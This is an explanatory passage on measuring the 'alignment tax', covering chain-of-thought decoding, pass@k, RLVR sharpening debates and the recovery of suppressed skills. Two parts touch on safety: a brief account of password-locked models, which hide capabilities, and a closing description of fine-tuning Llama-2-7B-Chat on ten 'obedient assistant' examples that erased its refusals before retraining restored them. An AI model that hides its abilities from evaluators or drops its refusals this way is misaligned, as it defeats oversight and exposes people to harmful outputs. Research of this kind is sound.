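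There are three usual ways to get a model to reason before it answers. *Token Signature* (2025) traces two of them to papers from 2022. Wei and colleagues put solved examples with their reasoning in the prompt, and Kojima and colleagues added the instruction "Let's think step by step". The third way is to train the model on worked solutions, or to reward it for correct final answers, until it reasons without being asked. According to *Token Signature*, reasoning helps a great deal in mathematics and symbolic puzzles but adds little on commonsense and factual questions. Letting only one model reason should therefore distort comparisons most in mathematics.

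A correct answer doesn't prove that the written steps produced it. *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) treats the process as two stages, in which the model writes reasoning from the question and then writes an answer from both. Because the question is still there in the second stage, the model can answer from it directly. It may silently correct a mistake in its reasoning, or choose an option because of its position in the list and justify the choice afterwards.

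### Scoring the first answer token

In many evaluations of base models, the prompt ends with "Answer:" and a program checks to which of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability as the next token. This method takes little compute and always yields an answer, but it gives the model no chance to reason first. If the evaluator lets the aligned model write a full response, and that model has learned to reason by default, only the aligned model works through the problem before answering, often for several paragraphs. This unequal treatment is easy to miss because the question may be worded identically for both models.

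Results in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* (Wang and Zhou, 2024) illustrate how much letting only one model reason can affect a comparison. On the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, the base version of PaLM-2 Large, a Google model from 2023, scored 34.8% with greedy decoding, which usually led it to answer directly, and 75.1% when the prompt told it to reason. The instruction-tuned version, which had been trained on worked reasoning, scored 67.8% without that instruction. An evaluator who used the base model's direct answers would report an alignment tax of −33.0 points, and one who added the instruction for the base model only would report +7.3. A fair comparison would also need the tuned model's score with the instruction.

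Reading the answer probabilities after the model has reasoned may not solve the problem. *Inferring from Logits* (2025) tried this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an aligned model, on college mathematics questions. Adding instructions and examples of reasoning to the prompt brought first-token scores closer to the scores of fully written answers. But the scores got worse when the program read the probabilities after the model had written its reasoning. This result covers one model on one subject, but it suggests that letting both models write complete answers is safer.

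### Chain-of-thought decoding

Wang and Zhou wanted to know whether a base model would reason without any instruction or examples. Their method, chain-of-thought decoding, changes only how a program picks the tokens:

1. The evaluator writes "Q:", the question and then "A:". Without this much formatting, a base model may simply continue the question.
2. The program takes the ten most probable first tokens instead of only the top one.
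3. The model completes each of the ten answers by greedy decoding.
4. The program finds the final answer in each branch, such as the last number, and calculates the model's confidence in it.
5. It returns the answer from the most confident branch. In another version, it adds up the confidence of all branches with the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

The confidence measure is:

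**confidence = (1/n) Σ (p₁ − p₂)**

The sum runs over the n tokens of the final answer, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely tokens at each position. A value near 1 means the model assigned little probability to any alternative.

In one example, a glass costs $5, every second glass costs 60% of that, and someone buys 16. PaLM-2 Large's greedy answer was $60, with a confidence of 0.029, and several other branches also gave $60, so a majority vote would have chosen it. In the branch from the tenth most probable first token, which began "We can calculate", the model worked through the discount and reached the correct answer, $64, with a confidence of 0.994.

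On the first 100 GSM8K questions, 88% of the most confident branches contained reasoning. Choosing the most confident branch scored 72%, against 44% for greedy decoding. Choosing the branch with the highest overall probability scored only 37%, so the most probable branch often didn't contain the model's best reasoning.

Wang and Zhou also ran Mistral-7B and its instruction-tuned version, both from 2023. The models are far behind current ones, but few studies report such a complete set of scores. MultiArith is a set of arithmetic word problems, and in the year parity test the model must say whether a celebrity was born in an even or odd year. Each arrow in the table goes from the score with greedy decoding to the score with chain-of-thought decoding, and the taxes are differences between the published scores.

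| Mistral-7B | Base model | Tuned model | Tax, both greedy | Tax, both with new decoding | Tax, new decoding for base only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GSM8K** | 9.9 → 25.1 | 31.2 → 38.2 | −21.3 | −13.1 | −6.1 |
| **MultiArith** | 14.3 → 45.7 | 37.8 → 66.5 | −23.5 | −20.8 | +7.9 |
| **Year parity** | 35.0 → 66.0 | 62.2 → 73.5 | −27.2 | −7.5 | +3.8 |

Using the new decoding for both models removed between about a tenth and three-quarters of the apparent gain from tuning. Using it for the base model alone would have turned a gain into a loss on two of the three tests. The tuned model also improved with the new decoding, because it still sometimes answered directly. The base model scored 35% on year parity, which is worse than guessing, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer.

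The method produces ten answers for every question, but the extra attempts don't explain most of the improvement. On GSM8K, a majority vote over ten ordinary samples gave the Mistral base model only 12.9%. Instructing Mistral to reason gave 17.5%, still less than the new decoding. For PaLM-2 Large, the instruction did better than the new decoding, at 75.1% against 63.2%. Combining the instruction with the version of the method that adds up confidence raised Mistral to 48.4% and PaLM-2 Large to 87.0%. A majority vote over ten samples with the same instruction came close to that for PaLM-2 Large, at 85.3%, but not for Mistral, at 39.4%.

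Changing the decoding also helps less as problems get harder. When PaLM-2 Large tracked a coin through a series of possible flips, the method raised its score from 70% to 94% with two flips but only from 48% to 55% with four. Wang and Zhou found that the branches usually contained correct reasoning for problems of one or two steps but often lacked it for problems of three or more. On the harder tasks, solved examples seemed to teach the model a procedure as well as prompt it to reason, so an evaluator who permits examples may be measuring a skill that the prompt partly supplied.

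Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reran the method in *GCoT-Decoding* and found similar gains. GSM8K scores rose from 10.5% to 21.9% for Mistral-7B, from 11.6% to 25.4% for Gemma-7B and from 17.9% to 36.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. They also identified two weaknesses. The program must locate the answer, which is hard when the answer is a free-form sentence, and the most probable first tokens often lead to near-copies of the same wrong answer. Their alternative spreads out the branches by starting them from the first tokens ranked 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. It scored 41.7% with Llama but did worse than the original method with Mistral and Gemma. The evidence that greedy decoding hides some reasoning is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular way of finding it.

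### A gain that reversed in thinking mode

Many newer models reason by default and have a setting that turns this off. With thinking mode on, a Qwen3 model writes its reasoning between an opening and a closing marker before it answers. *DoubtLess* (2026) reports that, for this mode, Qwen recommends a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and sampling from only the 20 most probable tokens.

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) trained Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning on mathematics and tested it on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The trained model scored 16.7 points higher than the starting model in plain greedy decoding, but 23.6 points lower with thinking mode on. The starting model already had a thinking mode and so was not a pure base model, which means these figures describe the effect of further training.

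The book's main text attributes both figures to the same checkpoint, but its appendix lists them under two training runs that used different number formats.

| AIME 2024 accuracy | Plain greedy decoding | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-14B before training** | 10.0% | 45.8% |
| **After training in BF16 (16-bit)** | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| **After training in FP8 (8-bit)** | 26.7% | 35.0% |

In both cases, a gain under greedy decoding becomes a loss in thinking mode, going from +10.0 to −23.6 points in one and from +16.7 to −10.8 in the other. The size of these changes is less certain. Each greedy score comes from a single run, and the gains amount to three and five problems. The thinking-mode scores are averages over several runs, and the 23.6-point loss is far larger than the variation between those runs. The 10.8-point loss could be chance, because it rests on only two runs of the trained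 model and their scores differed widely.

Verma attributes the greedy gain mostly to answer extraction. A grading program gives credit only if it can find a final answer in the expected place, such as inside a box. Reinforcement learning with such a grader rewards the model for reaching a readable answer as well as for correct mathematics. The starting model normally thinks first, so it may have been poor at reaching a readable answer when responding directly. Training could then raise the greedy score without improving the model's reasoning. The starting model's score in thinking mode fits this explanation. It was 45.8%, or almost 14 of 30 problems, while neither trained model solved more than eight with greedy decoding. Counting the answers the grader couldn't read before and after training would test the explanation directly.

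In another of Verma's examples, faulty answer extraction made the trained model look broken on GSM8K. Its thinking used up the whole token limit before it reached the boxed answer, so the grader fell back on an intermediate number from the working. With thinking off, a longer limit and a grader that accepted only boxed answers, the trained model scored 90.5% and the starting model 89.5%, a difference well within chance on 200 questions.

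The shortfall identity explains the AIME reversal. If the thinking-mode scores are the best available, the shortfall under greedy decoding was 35.8 points for the starting model and 2.2 for the BF16 model. The measured tax under greedy decoding is then 23.6 + 2.2 − 35.8, or −10.0, even though both models used the same settings.

Not every reinforcement learning run lowered the thinking-mode score. The two that did could change every weight in the model. A run that used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, scored 46.7% in thinking mode, about the same as the starting model.

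### Whether base models aim at correct answers

A true base model has no thinking mode to turn on, so it is harder to tell what its direct answers leave out. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, question whether those answers are even attempts to be correct. A base model has learned to continue text plausibly, and plausible text includes mistakes. For example, a good textbook may print a wrong answer to explain the error. A base model that has learned this pattern could answer a multiple-choice question with "C" and then explain why C is wrong. First-token scoring would record C as its answer and ignore the explanation.

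Chan and colleagues compare this to testing a tumour classifier on whether it can tell a patient's sex from a scan. Any success would be incidental, and the classifier's errors would reveal little about how a model trained for that task would perform. They conclude that a base model's wrong answer is ambiguous, because the model may lack the skill or may not be following the instruction to answer correctly. Instruction tuning makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

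Their experiment used 13 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Half of the 15,200 prompts had the form "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," where "Sam made dinner" is a valid conclusion. In the other half, the second sentence was "Sam made dinner," from which it does not follow that Ann had lunch. Most of the models usually completed both kinds of prompt with the clause that had not yet been repeated. Chan and colleagues argue that copying alone would produce this result, and that the copied clause would happen to be a valid conclusion in the first kind of prompt.

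The experiment shows that a correct answer can come from a shallow pattern, which is a useful warning about easy tests. It is weaker evidence that correctness doesn't affect what base models write, because all the prompts follow two templates and ending on "Therefore," strongly encourages a model to supply the missing clause. The experiment included no instruction-tuned models, so it can't show that tuning would fix the error. People commonly make the same error.

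The best reply is that a well-built prompt can make the correct answer the plausible continuation. If a prompt is formatted as an answer key and its first five answers are right, a model that predicts text well should also get the sixth right if it can. OpenAI used this when it compared the two versions of GPT-4 only on multiple-choice exams, with solved examples in the prompt. The base model's average of 73.7% would be very hard to explain if its answers didn't depend on which option was correct.

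Chan and colleagues accept that examples could work in theory, but object that the model may copy only their format or how often each answer appears. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) gives some support to both sides. It found that models take the structure of their reasoning, such as words for actions and the order of events, from the examples, but take most of the specific content from the new question. The models are therefore doing more than copying an answer, but this doesn't establish that they are trying to get the answer right.

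Experiments could settle some of this disagreement. The textbook example implies that base models will often retract their first answer if the evaluator lets them keep writing, and evaluators could count how often they do. I expect retractions to be rare after a series of correct examples, but Chan and colleagues offer only anecdotal evidence on how base models continue.

A second test would compare a base model's accuracy when its examples have correct answers with its accuracy when examples in the same format have wrong ones. If the context determines what the model aims at, wrong examples should lower its accuracy. Min and colleagues found that the correctness of the examples matters much less than their format. This counts somewhat against the reply, since it suggests that examples don't work mainly by indicating that correct answers are wanted. But a question-and-answer format may already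 make the correct answer the most plausible one, so that correct examples add little.

The logic prompts could provide a more direct test. An evaluator could add solved examples before them, including some where the correct answer is that nothing follows, and then test the model on argument forms that the examples didn't cover. If the base model began to separate valid from invalid arguments, its earlier errors came from the prompt. If no prompt helped but brief training in following instructions, with no logic lessons, did, then prompting had failed to bring out much of the model's ability, and Chan and colleagues would be right to distrust the base model's score. If both failed, the most likely explanation would be that the model lacks the skill.

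## Counting one attempt or many

A base model that answers wrongly on one attempt may reason its way to the right answer on the next. Evaluators credit this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. The choice of k can decide whether training appears to have helped or harmed a model, even when the base and trained models get the same number of attempts.

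### Estimating pass@k

The obvious method is to sample k answers to each problem and see whether any is correct. Each problem then scores either 0 or 1, so the result varies a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues proposed a steadier method in 2021 for models that write code. The evaluator samples n answers, where n is at least k, and counts the c correct ones. The estimate for that problem is:

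**pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)**

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers that are all wrong. The fraction C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) is therefore the chance that k answers picked at random from the sample are all wrong. The evaluator averages the estimates over all the problems.

Suppose a model gets two of ten answers right. Of the 252 ways to choose five of the ten, 56 include only wrong answers, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 77.8%. Treating 2/10 as the chance of success on each attempt gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67.2%. This second estimate is too low on average because it allows the same answer to be drawn twice, an error that Tang and colleagues corrected in score curves.

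The formula doesn't help when k equals n, its largest possible value, because there is only one way to choose the answers, so each problem again scores 0 or 1.

### An example in which the tax changes sign

Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. After training, it has an 80% chance per attempt on half of the problems and never solves the rest. If the attempts are independent, the base model's pass@k is 1 − 0.9ᵏ and the trained model's is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2ᵏ).

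| Attempts (k) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | 10.0% | 19.0% | 34.4% | 46.9% | 52.2% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| **Trained model** | 40.0% | 48.0% | 49.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| **Tax, in points** | −30.0 | −29.0 | −15.5 | −3.1 | +2.2 | +31.5 | +49.9 |

The curves cross between six and seven attempts. Training appears to raise the score by 30 points with one attempt and to lower it by 50 points with 64 attempts. Both figures are correct, because pass@1 measures how often a model is right, while pass@k at large k approaches the share of problems that it ever gets right. Whether the latter matters to a user depends partly on whether the user can tell which answer is correct. The permitted methods include the choice of how many attempts to make, so a best achievable score is undefined until the evaluator fixes k.

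Models given the same number of attempts can also use different amounts of computation. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote AIME answers twice as long as its base model's. If the same were true here, a fixed token budget would allow the base model two attempts for each of the trained model's, and the base model would be ahead by the trained model's fourth attempt.

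### Base models that overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such crossings in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RLVR, so the differences at one attempt are gains from training for reasoning, not losses from alignment. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, along with versions that other groups had trained directly from these base models. The six mathematics tests ranged from grade-school problems to AIME 2024. The programming and visual reasoning comparisons started from models that had already had some post-training.

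Every model was sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, with a limit of 16,384 tokens in the mathematics tests. The trained models led with one attempt per question (k = 1), but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, one trained model led its base model by nearly 30 points at k = 1 but eventually fell behind. The programming and visual results followed much the same pattern.

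Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves. The table gives the scores for GRPO on 821 test problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics.

| GRPO training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 | Tax at k = 1 | Tax at k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0 (base model)** | 10.2% | 69.1% | – | – |
| **150** | 25.1% | 68.3% | −14.9 | +0.8 |
| **300** | 27.1% | 66.6% | −16.9 | +2.5 |
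| **450** | 28.3% | 63.9% | −18.1 | +5.2 |

Longer training kept raising the score for one attempt and lowering the score for 256 attempts. By the end, the 256-attempt score had fallen by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems, which is too many to attribute to chance.

Some of the paper's own figures don't fully support its general claim that base models overtake trained ones on every benchmark. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms on Qwen2.5-7B. On MATH-500, all six trained versions solved slightly more problems in 256 attempts than the base model did (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%), and on the Omni-MATH test problems three of the six did. These differences are tiny, and MATH-500 leaves little room for improvement because the base model already solves 96% of it. A safer reading is that RLVR hardly changes pass@256 at first and lowers it if training continues.

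Two models with equal scores could have solved different problems, so the researchers listed which problems each model solved at least once. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the base model had missed. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR mainly sharpens what the base model can already do. They also found that the base model assigned the trained model's solutions about as much probability as its own more typical answers. This is consistent with sharpening, but they checked only 16 of the trained model's answers to each of two problems.

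Post-training doesn't always make the pass@k curves of the base and trained models cross. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on a stronger model's solutions, had a much higher pass@k than its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k tested. Yue and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can learn new ways of reasoning from a teacher, whereas RLVR only rewards the model's own attempts.

The base models got no worked examples in these tests. Yue and colleagues wanted to use identical prompts for both models, and accepted that the base models would often give badly formatted or meaningless answers. On MATH-500 they measured 34.5% for Qwen2.5-7B at one attempt, while Talwar and colleagues got 63.1% from the same model at a temperature of 0.25. Much of the gain to 74.4% after GRPO may therefore reflect a base score that was lower than the model could achieve. The lack of examples also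 makes it more convincing that the base models overtook the trained ones when given many attempts.

### Disputes about the measurement

With enough attempts, a model can solve problems under pass@k by luck. Yue and colleagues concede that at an astronomically large k, even choosing tokens uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct solution. They reply that the base models succeed at k = 128 or 1,024, which are practical numbers of attempts to run. But on a test with short answers, lucky guesses become likely at much smaller k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would solve about 12% of the problems in 128 attempts and 64% in 1,024. Out of 30 problems, 64% is about 19, as many as the trained model solved. This is not an estimate of how often real models were lucky, because they don't guess uniformly and tend to repeat the same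 wrong answers. But since random guessing can score this well, a correct final answer at k = 1,024 is weak evidence of reasoning.

The researchers anticipated this objection and read the solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. For AIME, they first removed the problems that the base model could occasionally get right without reasoning. They found at least one valid solution to five of the base model's six rarely solved problems, after leaving out an ambiguous case, and to four of the trained model's six. On GSM8K, they found at least one for 24 of 25 problems with the base model and 23 of 25 with the trained model.

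Whether a solution is valid is partly a matter of judgement. One of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct contains two arithmetic errors that cancel out. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The method is sound and the final answer is right, but a strict checker would reject the solution.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed CoT-pass@k, a stricter metric that counts an attempt only if both the chain of thought and the final answer are correct. Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) review the evidence on RLVR in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and report that training often produces larger gains on this metric than on answers alone.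 If the base models' late successes are mostly lucky, the stricter count would remove them and the curves might never cross. The hand checks showed no sign that luck favoured the base model, but they covered only six AIME problems per model, which is too few to settle the question.

CoT-pass@k is good at excluding solutions that make no sense, but a model could still write a sensible solution that had little effect on its choice of answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* challenges the assumption that reasoning trained by RLVR reliably represents how a model reaches its answer.

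A model can also get an answer from memory without solving the problem. Tu and colleagues showed models the first 80% of a problem's text and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the correct final answer for 58.0% of MATH-500 problems and 52.5% of AMC 2023 problems, but for none from the newer AIME 2025. This suggests that some older test problems were in its pretraining data. It is unclear whether this favors the base model or the trained one, because the trained model starts with the same memorized material. But solving an old problem once in many attempts may not require much reasoning.

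Decoding settings also affect the comparison. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found that raising the temperature or top-p of a trained model improved its pass@k at large k. After RLVR, a setting that works well for one attempt may produce nearly identical answers across a hundred attempts. Yue and colleagues had tested this explanation by raising the trained model's temperature until its output was about as varied as the base model's. The trained model improved slightly but remained behind the base model at large k, so decoding settings explain only part of the gap. To get the best score from each model, an evaluator would have to choose a separate temperature for each model at each value of k.

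### Limits on how far the result extends

Other replies accept pass@k as a measure but find cases in which training raises it at large k. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models on 92,000 problems from six fields, including logic puzzles and questions about tables. On AIME 2024, the curves for the base and trained 7-billion-parameter models crossed at k = 64, as Yue and colleagues would predict. At 32 billion parameters, the trained model stayed ahead at every k tested. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues found a crossing on AIME 2024 for DAPO-32B, which also started from Qwen2.5-32B. The two studies used different training data and decoding settings, and curves that have not crossed by the last k tested may still cross at a larger k.

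The clearest gains in this study came on the Zebra Puzzle, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. Both trained models solved puzzles that their base models did not solve within the attempts allowed. Cheng and colleagues suggest that such puzzles are rarer in pretraining data than mathematics, so there is more left to learn. But part of the gain may come from answer format. Other RLVR models, trained mainly on mathematics or science, scored between 0.07% and 1.16% on these puzzles, against 39.4% and 45.2% for the models trained on them. The grader gives partial credit, so even a poor attempt should earn something. Scores this close to zero suggest that the grader often couldn't parse the answers.

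Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided uncertainty about pretraining data by creating all the data themselves. They trained models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems that needed two to ten operations. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges and measured pass@128, counting an answer as correct only if every step was also correct.

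Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128 on problems with two to ten operations, whatever the training range. The base model's pass@128 was already close to its maximum on these problems, so it had little room to rise. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 both on problems in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42%. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard worked less reliably. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning adds new ability only if pretraining has left room for it and the training problems are just beyond what the model can reliably do.

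Another experiment changed the setting of the problems, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to a new setting only if pretraining had included a little of that setting, and about 1% of the data was enough. These results can reconcile much of the earlier disagreement, since Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily. But the models are tiny and the problems all share one structure, so the thresholds are unlikely to apply to large models.

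In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) instead attribute sharpening to the supervised stage before reinforcement learning. They applied reinforcement learning to a 1-billion-parameter model at various stages of pretraining, and this raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. A supervised stage can't explain the mathematics results of Yue and colleagues, whose models went straight from pretraining to RLVR. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts, and many of the reported crossings occur at higher numbers of attempts. They did make a reasonable effort with their base model, giving it eight worked examples, the number that worked best for it.

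### The 2026 curriculum result

GRPO has a specific difficulty with problems a model can't yet solve. It samples a group of answers to each problem and rewards each answer relative to the rest:

**advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation**

In practice, the denominator includes a small constant to prevent division by zero. If every answer in the group is wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on training. This is most likely to happen with the problems that could extend the model's abilities.

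Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this with three rounds of training. Each round had the following steps:

1. They sampled up to 256 answers to each training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the model needed.
2. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what it could solve.
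3. They ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

Across five models and three mathematics tests, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The starting models had failed on a combined 538 test problems in 256 attempts, and 226 of these became solvable. The trained models failed on 350, however, so they must have lost 38 problems that the starting models had solved. (These counts may not be exact. The pass@256 scores for one starting model imply about 53 unsolved problems, not the 86 in the count.)

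This result limits the scope of the claim about RLVR but does not contradict it. The method includes solutions from a teacher, and Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model can raise the whole curve. Cai and colleagues showed that very few such solutions may be enough when reinforcement learning follows, but the gain does not come from reinforcement learning alone.

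The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen2.5-7B scored 17.7% on MATH-500 at one attempt, about half of what Yue and colleagues measured. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a recent reasoning model, scored 15.2% on MATH-500 and 0% on AIME 2024, while the much smaller R1-Distill-1.5B scored 84.9% and 28.7% in tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Scores so far below a smaller related model's probably mean that answers hit a length limit or that the grader couldn't parse them. If so, the starting models could already solve some of the 226 problems, and the training partly taught them to finish their answers in a format the grader could parse.

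### Near-identical answers after alignment

Extra attempts help only if they differ from one another. Suppose two models each answer half of all questions correctly on a single attempt. If the first has an even chance on every question each time, ten attempts will solve 99.9% of them. If the second gives the same answer to a question every time, ten attempts will still solve only 50%.

Alignment can make a model repeat itself. *The Alignment Tax* compares the aligned version of Qwen3-14B with its base model on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, with each model answering every question ten times at temperature 1. The aligned model's ten answers all fell into a single cluster on 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1.0% for the base model. On those questions, the aligned model's second to tenth attempts added almost nothing.

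The paper presents these as clusters of meaning, but its main method groups answers by how many pairs of adjacent characters they share. That could group two answers that differ in one crucial word, or separate two that make the same point in different words. On the full set of 790 questions, a method based on numerical representations of meaning put all ten of the aligned model's answers in one cluster 79% of the time, against 40% for the character method. Sampling at a higher temperature only partly reduced the repetition, since 38% of the questions in a smaller test still had a single cluster at temperature 1.5.

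Qwen3-14B seems to be an extreme case. The character method gave 5.5% for the aligned version of Llama-3.2-3B and 1.0% for aligned Mistral-7B. For another model built on Mistral, the rate rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. After similar training, the rate for Tulu-3, a Llama-based model, was only 0.5%. Longer answers had far less repetition in one test but about as much in another, so the role of answer length is unclear.

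These rates measure similarity, not correctness, so they can't be converted into a loss of pass@10. For example, a model whose ten answers are all the same loses nothing if that answer is right. But a tax measured at one attempt would not include any loss of this kind, and the aligned model could look equal or better at k = 1 while gaining much less than the base model from further attempts.

### Unequal numbers of attempts

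The comparisons so far gave both models the same number of attempts. According to Tu and colleagues, researchers often report pass@k for an RLVR model but allow the base model far fewer attempts, such as one or five. In the invented example, the trained model scores 50.0% with 16 attempts and the base model scores 41.0% with five, so training appears to add 9 points. When both models get 16 attempts, the base model is 31.5 points ahead.

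In the third version of the paper, this mismatch is the first of three reasons why many headline gains from RLVR "are not yet well validated". The other two are that trained models confidently answer questions they would previously have declined, and that test questions leak into the training data.

A table in the first version compares published scores for trained models with scores from a standardised test, which averages 32 single attempts per problem. Some differences are large. Open-RS3's published AIME 2024 score was 46.7%, against 30.9% in the standardised test, and STILL-3's was 39.3%, against 31.5%. The published score was higher in eight of the 14 comparisons and lower in the other six. The table includes no base models, so it can't show how much any gap between a base model and its trained version would shrink under the standardised test.

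The STILL-3 case is also poor evidence about unequal attempts. Its developers averaged 64 samples, and that average has the same expected value as the average of 32, so the extra samples should not have raised the published score, although Tu and colleagues attribute the high score to them. Extra samples would raise the score only if a problem counted as solved when any sample was correct. Differences in prompt templates, test versions or decoding settings, some of which Tu and colleagues also mention, are more likely causes. Papers use similar labels for different scores: avg@64 is a more precise estimate of pass@1, maj@64 takes the most common of 64 answers, and pass@64 needs only one correct answer.

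Tu and colleagues recommend using the same k for both models and publishing a curve of accuracy against k, along with the decoding settings and the variation between runs. The curve requires no further sampling, because an evaluator who has n answers to each problem can use the estimator for every k up to n. If the evaluator in the invented example had published both curves, readers would have seen them cross at seven attempts.

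## Recovering skills that alignment may have suppressed

Sampling a model hundreds of times can reveal a skill that it shows only rarely, but not if alignment training has made correct answers so improbable that none turns up. In that case, training may have erased the skill, or it may have only suppressed it, so that a few solved examples or a little more training would be enough for the model to show it again.

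An ordinary benchmark score doesn't show whether alignment removed a skill or only suppressed it. Suppose a base model scores 70 at best and two aligned versions of it both score 50. One stays at 50 whatever the evaluator tries, so alignment really has lowered its best score by 20 points. The other reaches 70 after brief fine-tuning, so its best-achievable tax is zero and the 20-point gap was the aligned model's shortfall.

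*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between showing a skill and having it. By its definition, a model has a skill if some reasonable prompt brings out good answers, and a prompt is reasonable only if it doesn't supply the skill itself. For example, a prompt can tell the model to imitate a professional translator but can't include a French–English dictionary. Fine-tuning needs a similar restriction, but the line is harder to draw because enough training can teach a model a great deal.

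### Spurious forgetting

It is easier to tell whether knowledge has survived if the model could have got it from only one place. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and employer's city. They then trained a language model from scratch in three stages:

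1. The model read statements about 100,000 of the people.
2. It learned to answer questions about the same people. This taught it how to answer, but no new facts.
3. It learned to answer questions about 20,000 people who had not appeared before.

Accuracy on the questions from stage 2 fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of stage 3, then rose slowly to about 20%. Those 150 steps were about 0.25% of the 62,500 planned for each fine-tuning stage. Zheng and colleagues doubted that the model could lose so many facts so quickly.

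To find out, they took copies of the model saved throughout training, fine-tuned each with one pass through half of the stage 2 questions, and tested it on the other half. Learning one invented person's birthday doesn't reveal anyone else's, so a model that had lost the facts would score close to zero. Accuracy after this recovery training was nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and still 96% for copies from the end of stage 3. Only about 4 points of the fall were lasting, and the rest was spurious, hence the paper's title. The comparison may understate the recovery, since answers after recovery training had to match exactly, while the earlier low scores came from a test that checked only the first token.

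However, the recovery training used half of the questions about 100,000 people with six facts each, which is about 300,000 questions if there was one per fact. The experiment therefore shows that the facts survived, but not that an evaluator could have recovered them with little training.

Zheng and colleagues say the model lost "task alignment", meaning the ability to apply its knowledge to a particular task. The term is unrelated to training a model to be helpful or harmless. Their analysis of the weights suggests that the first 150 steps largely reversed the changes made in stage 2, especially in the layers nearest the input. Freezing those layers during later training raised accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, twice the best result from the other methods they tried that don't reuse old data. That is still far below 96%, so recovering the knowledge afterwards is easier than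 keeping it accessible throughout.

They saw something similar in a real aligned model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, when they trained it on eight tasks in turn. Accuracy on an earlier task sometimes dropped to zero during training on one task and rebounded during the next.

Their safety experiment is more striking but harder to interpret. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions. Zheng and colleagues then fine-tuned it for ten passes on ten examples, taken from earlier work by Qi and colleagues, that redefine it as a completely obedient assistant. Its safety score fell from 100% to 0%. When they fine-tuned it again on ten harmful requests, each paired with a refusal from the original model, the score rose to about 99%.

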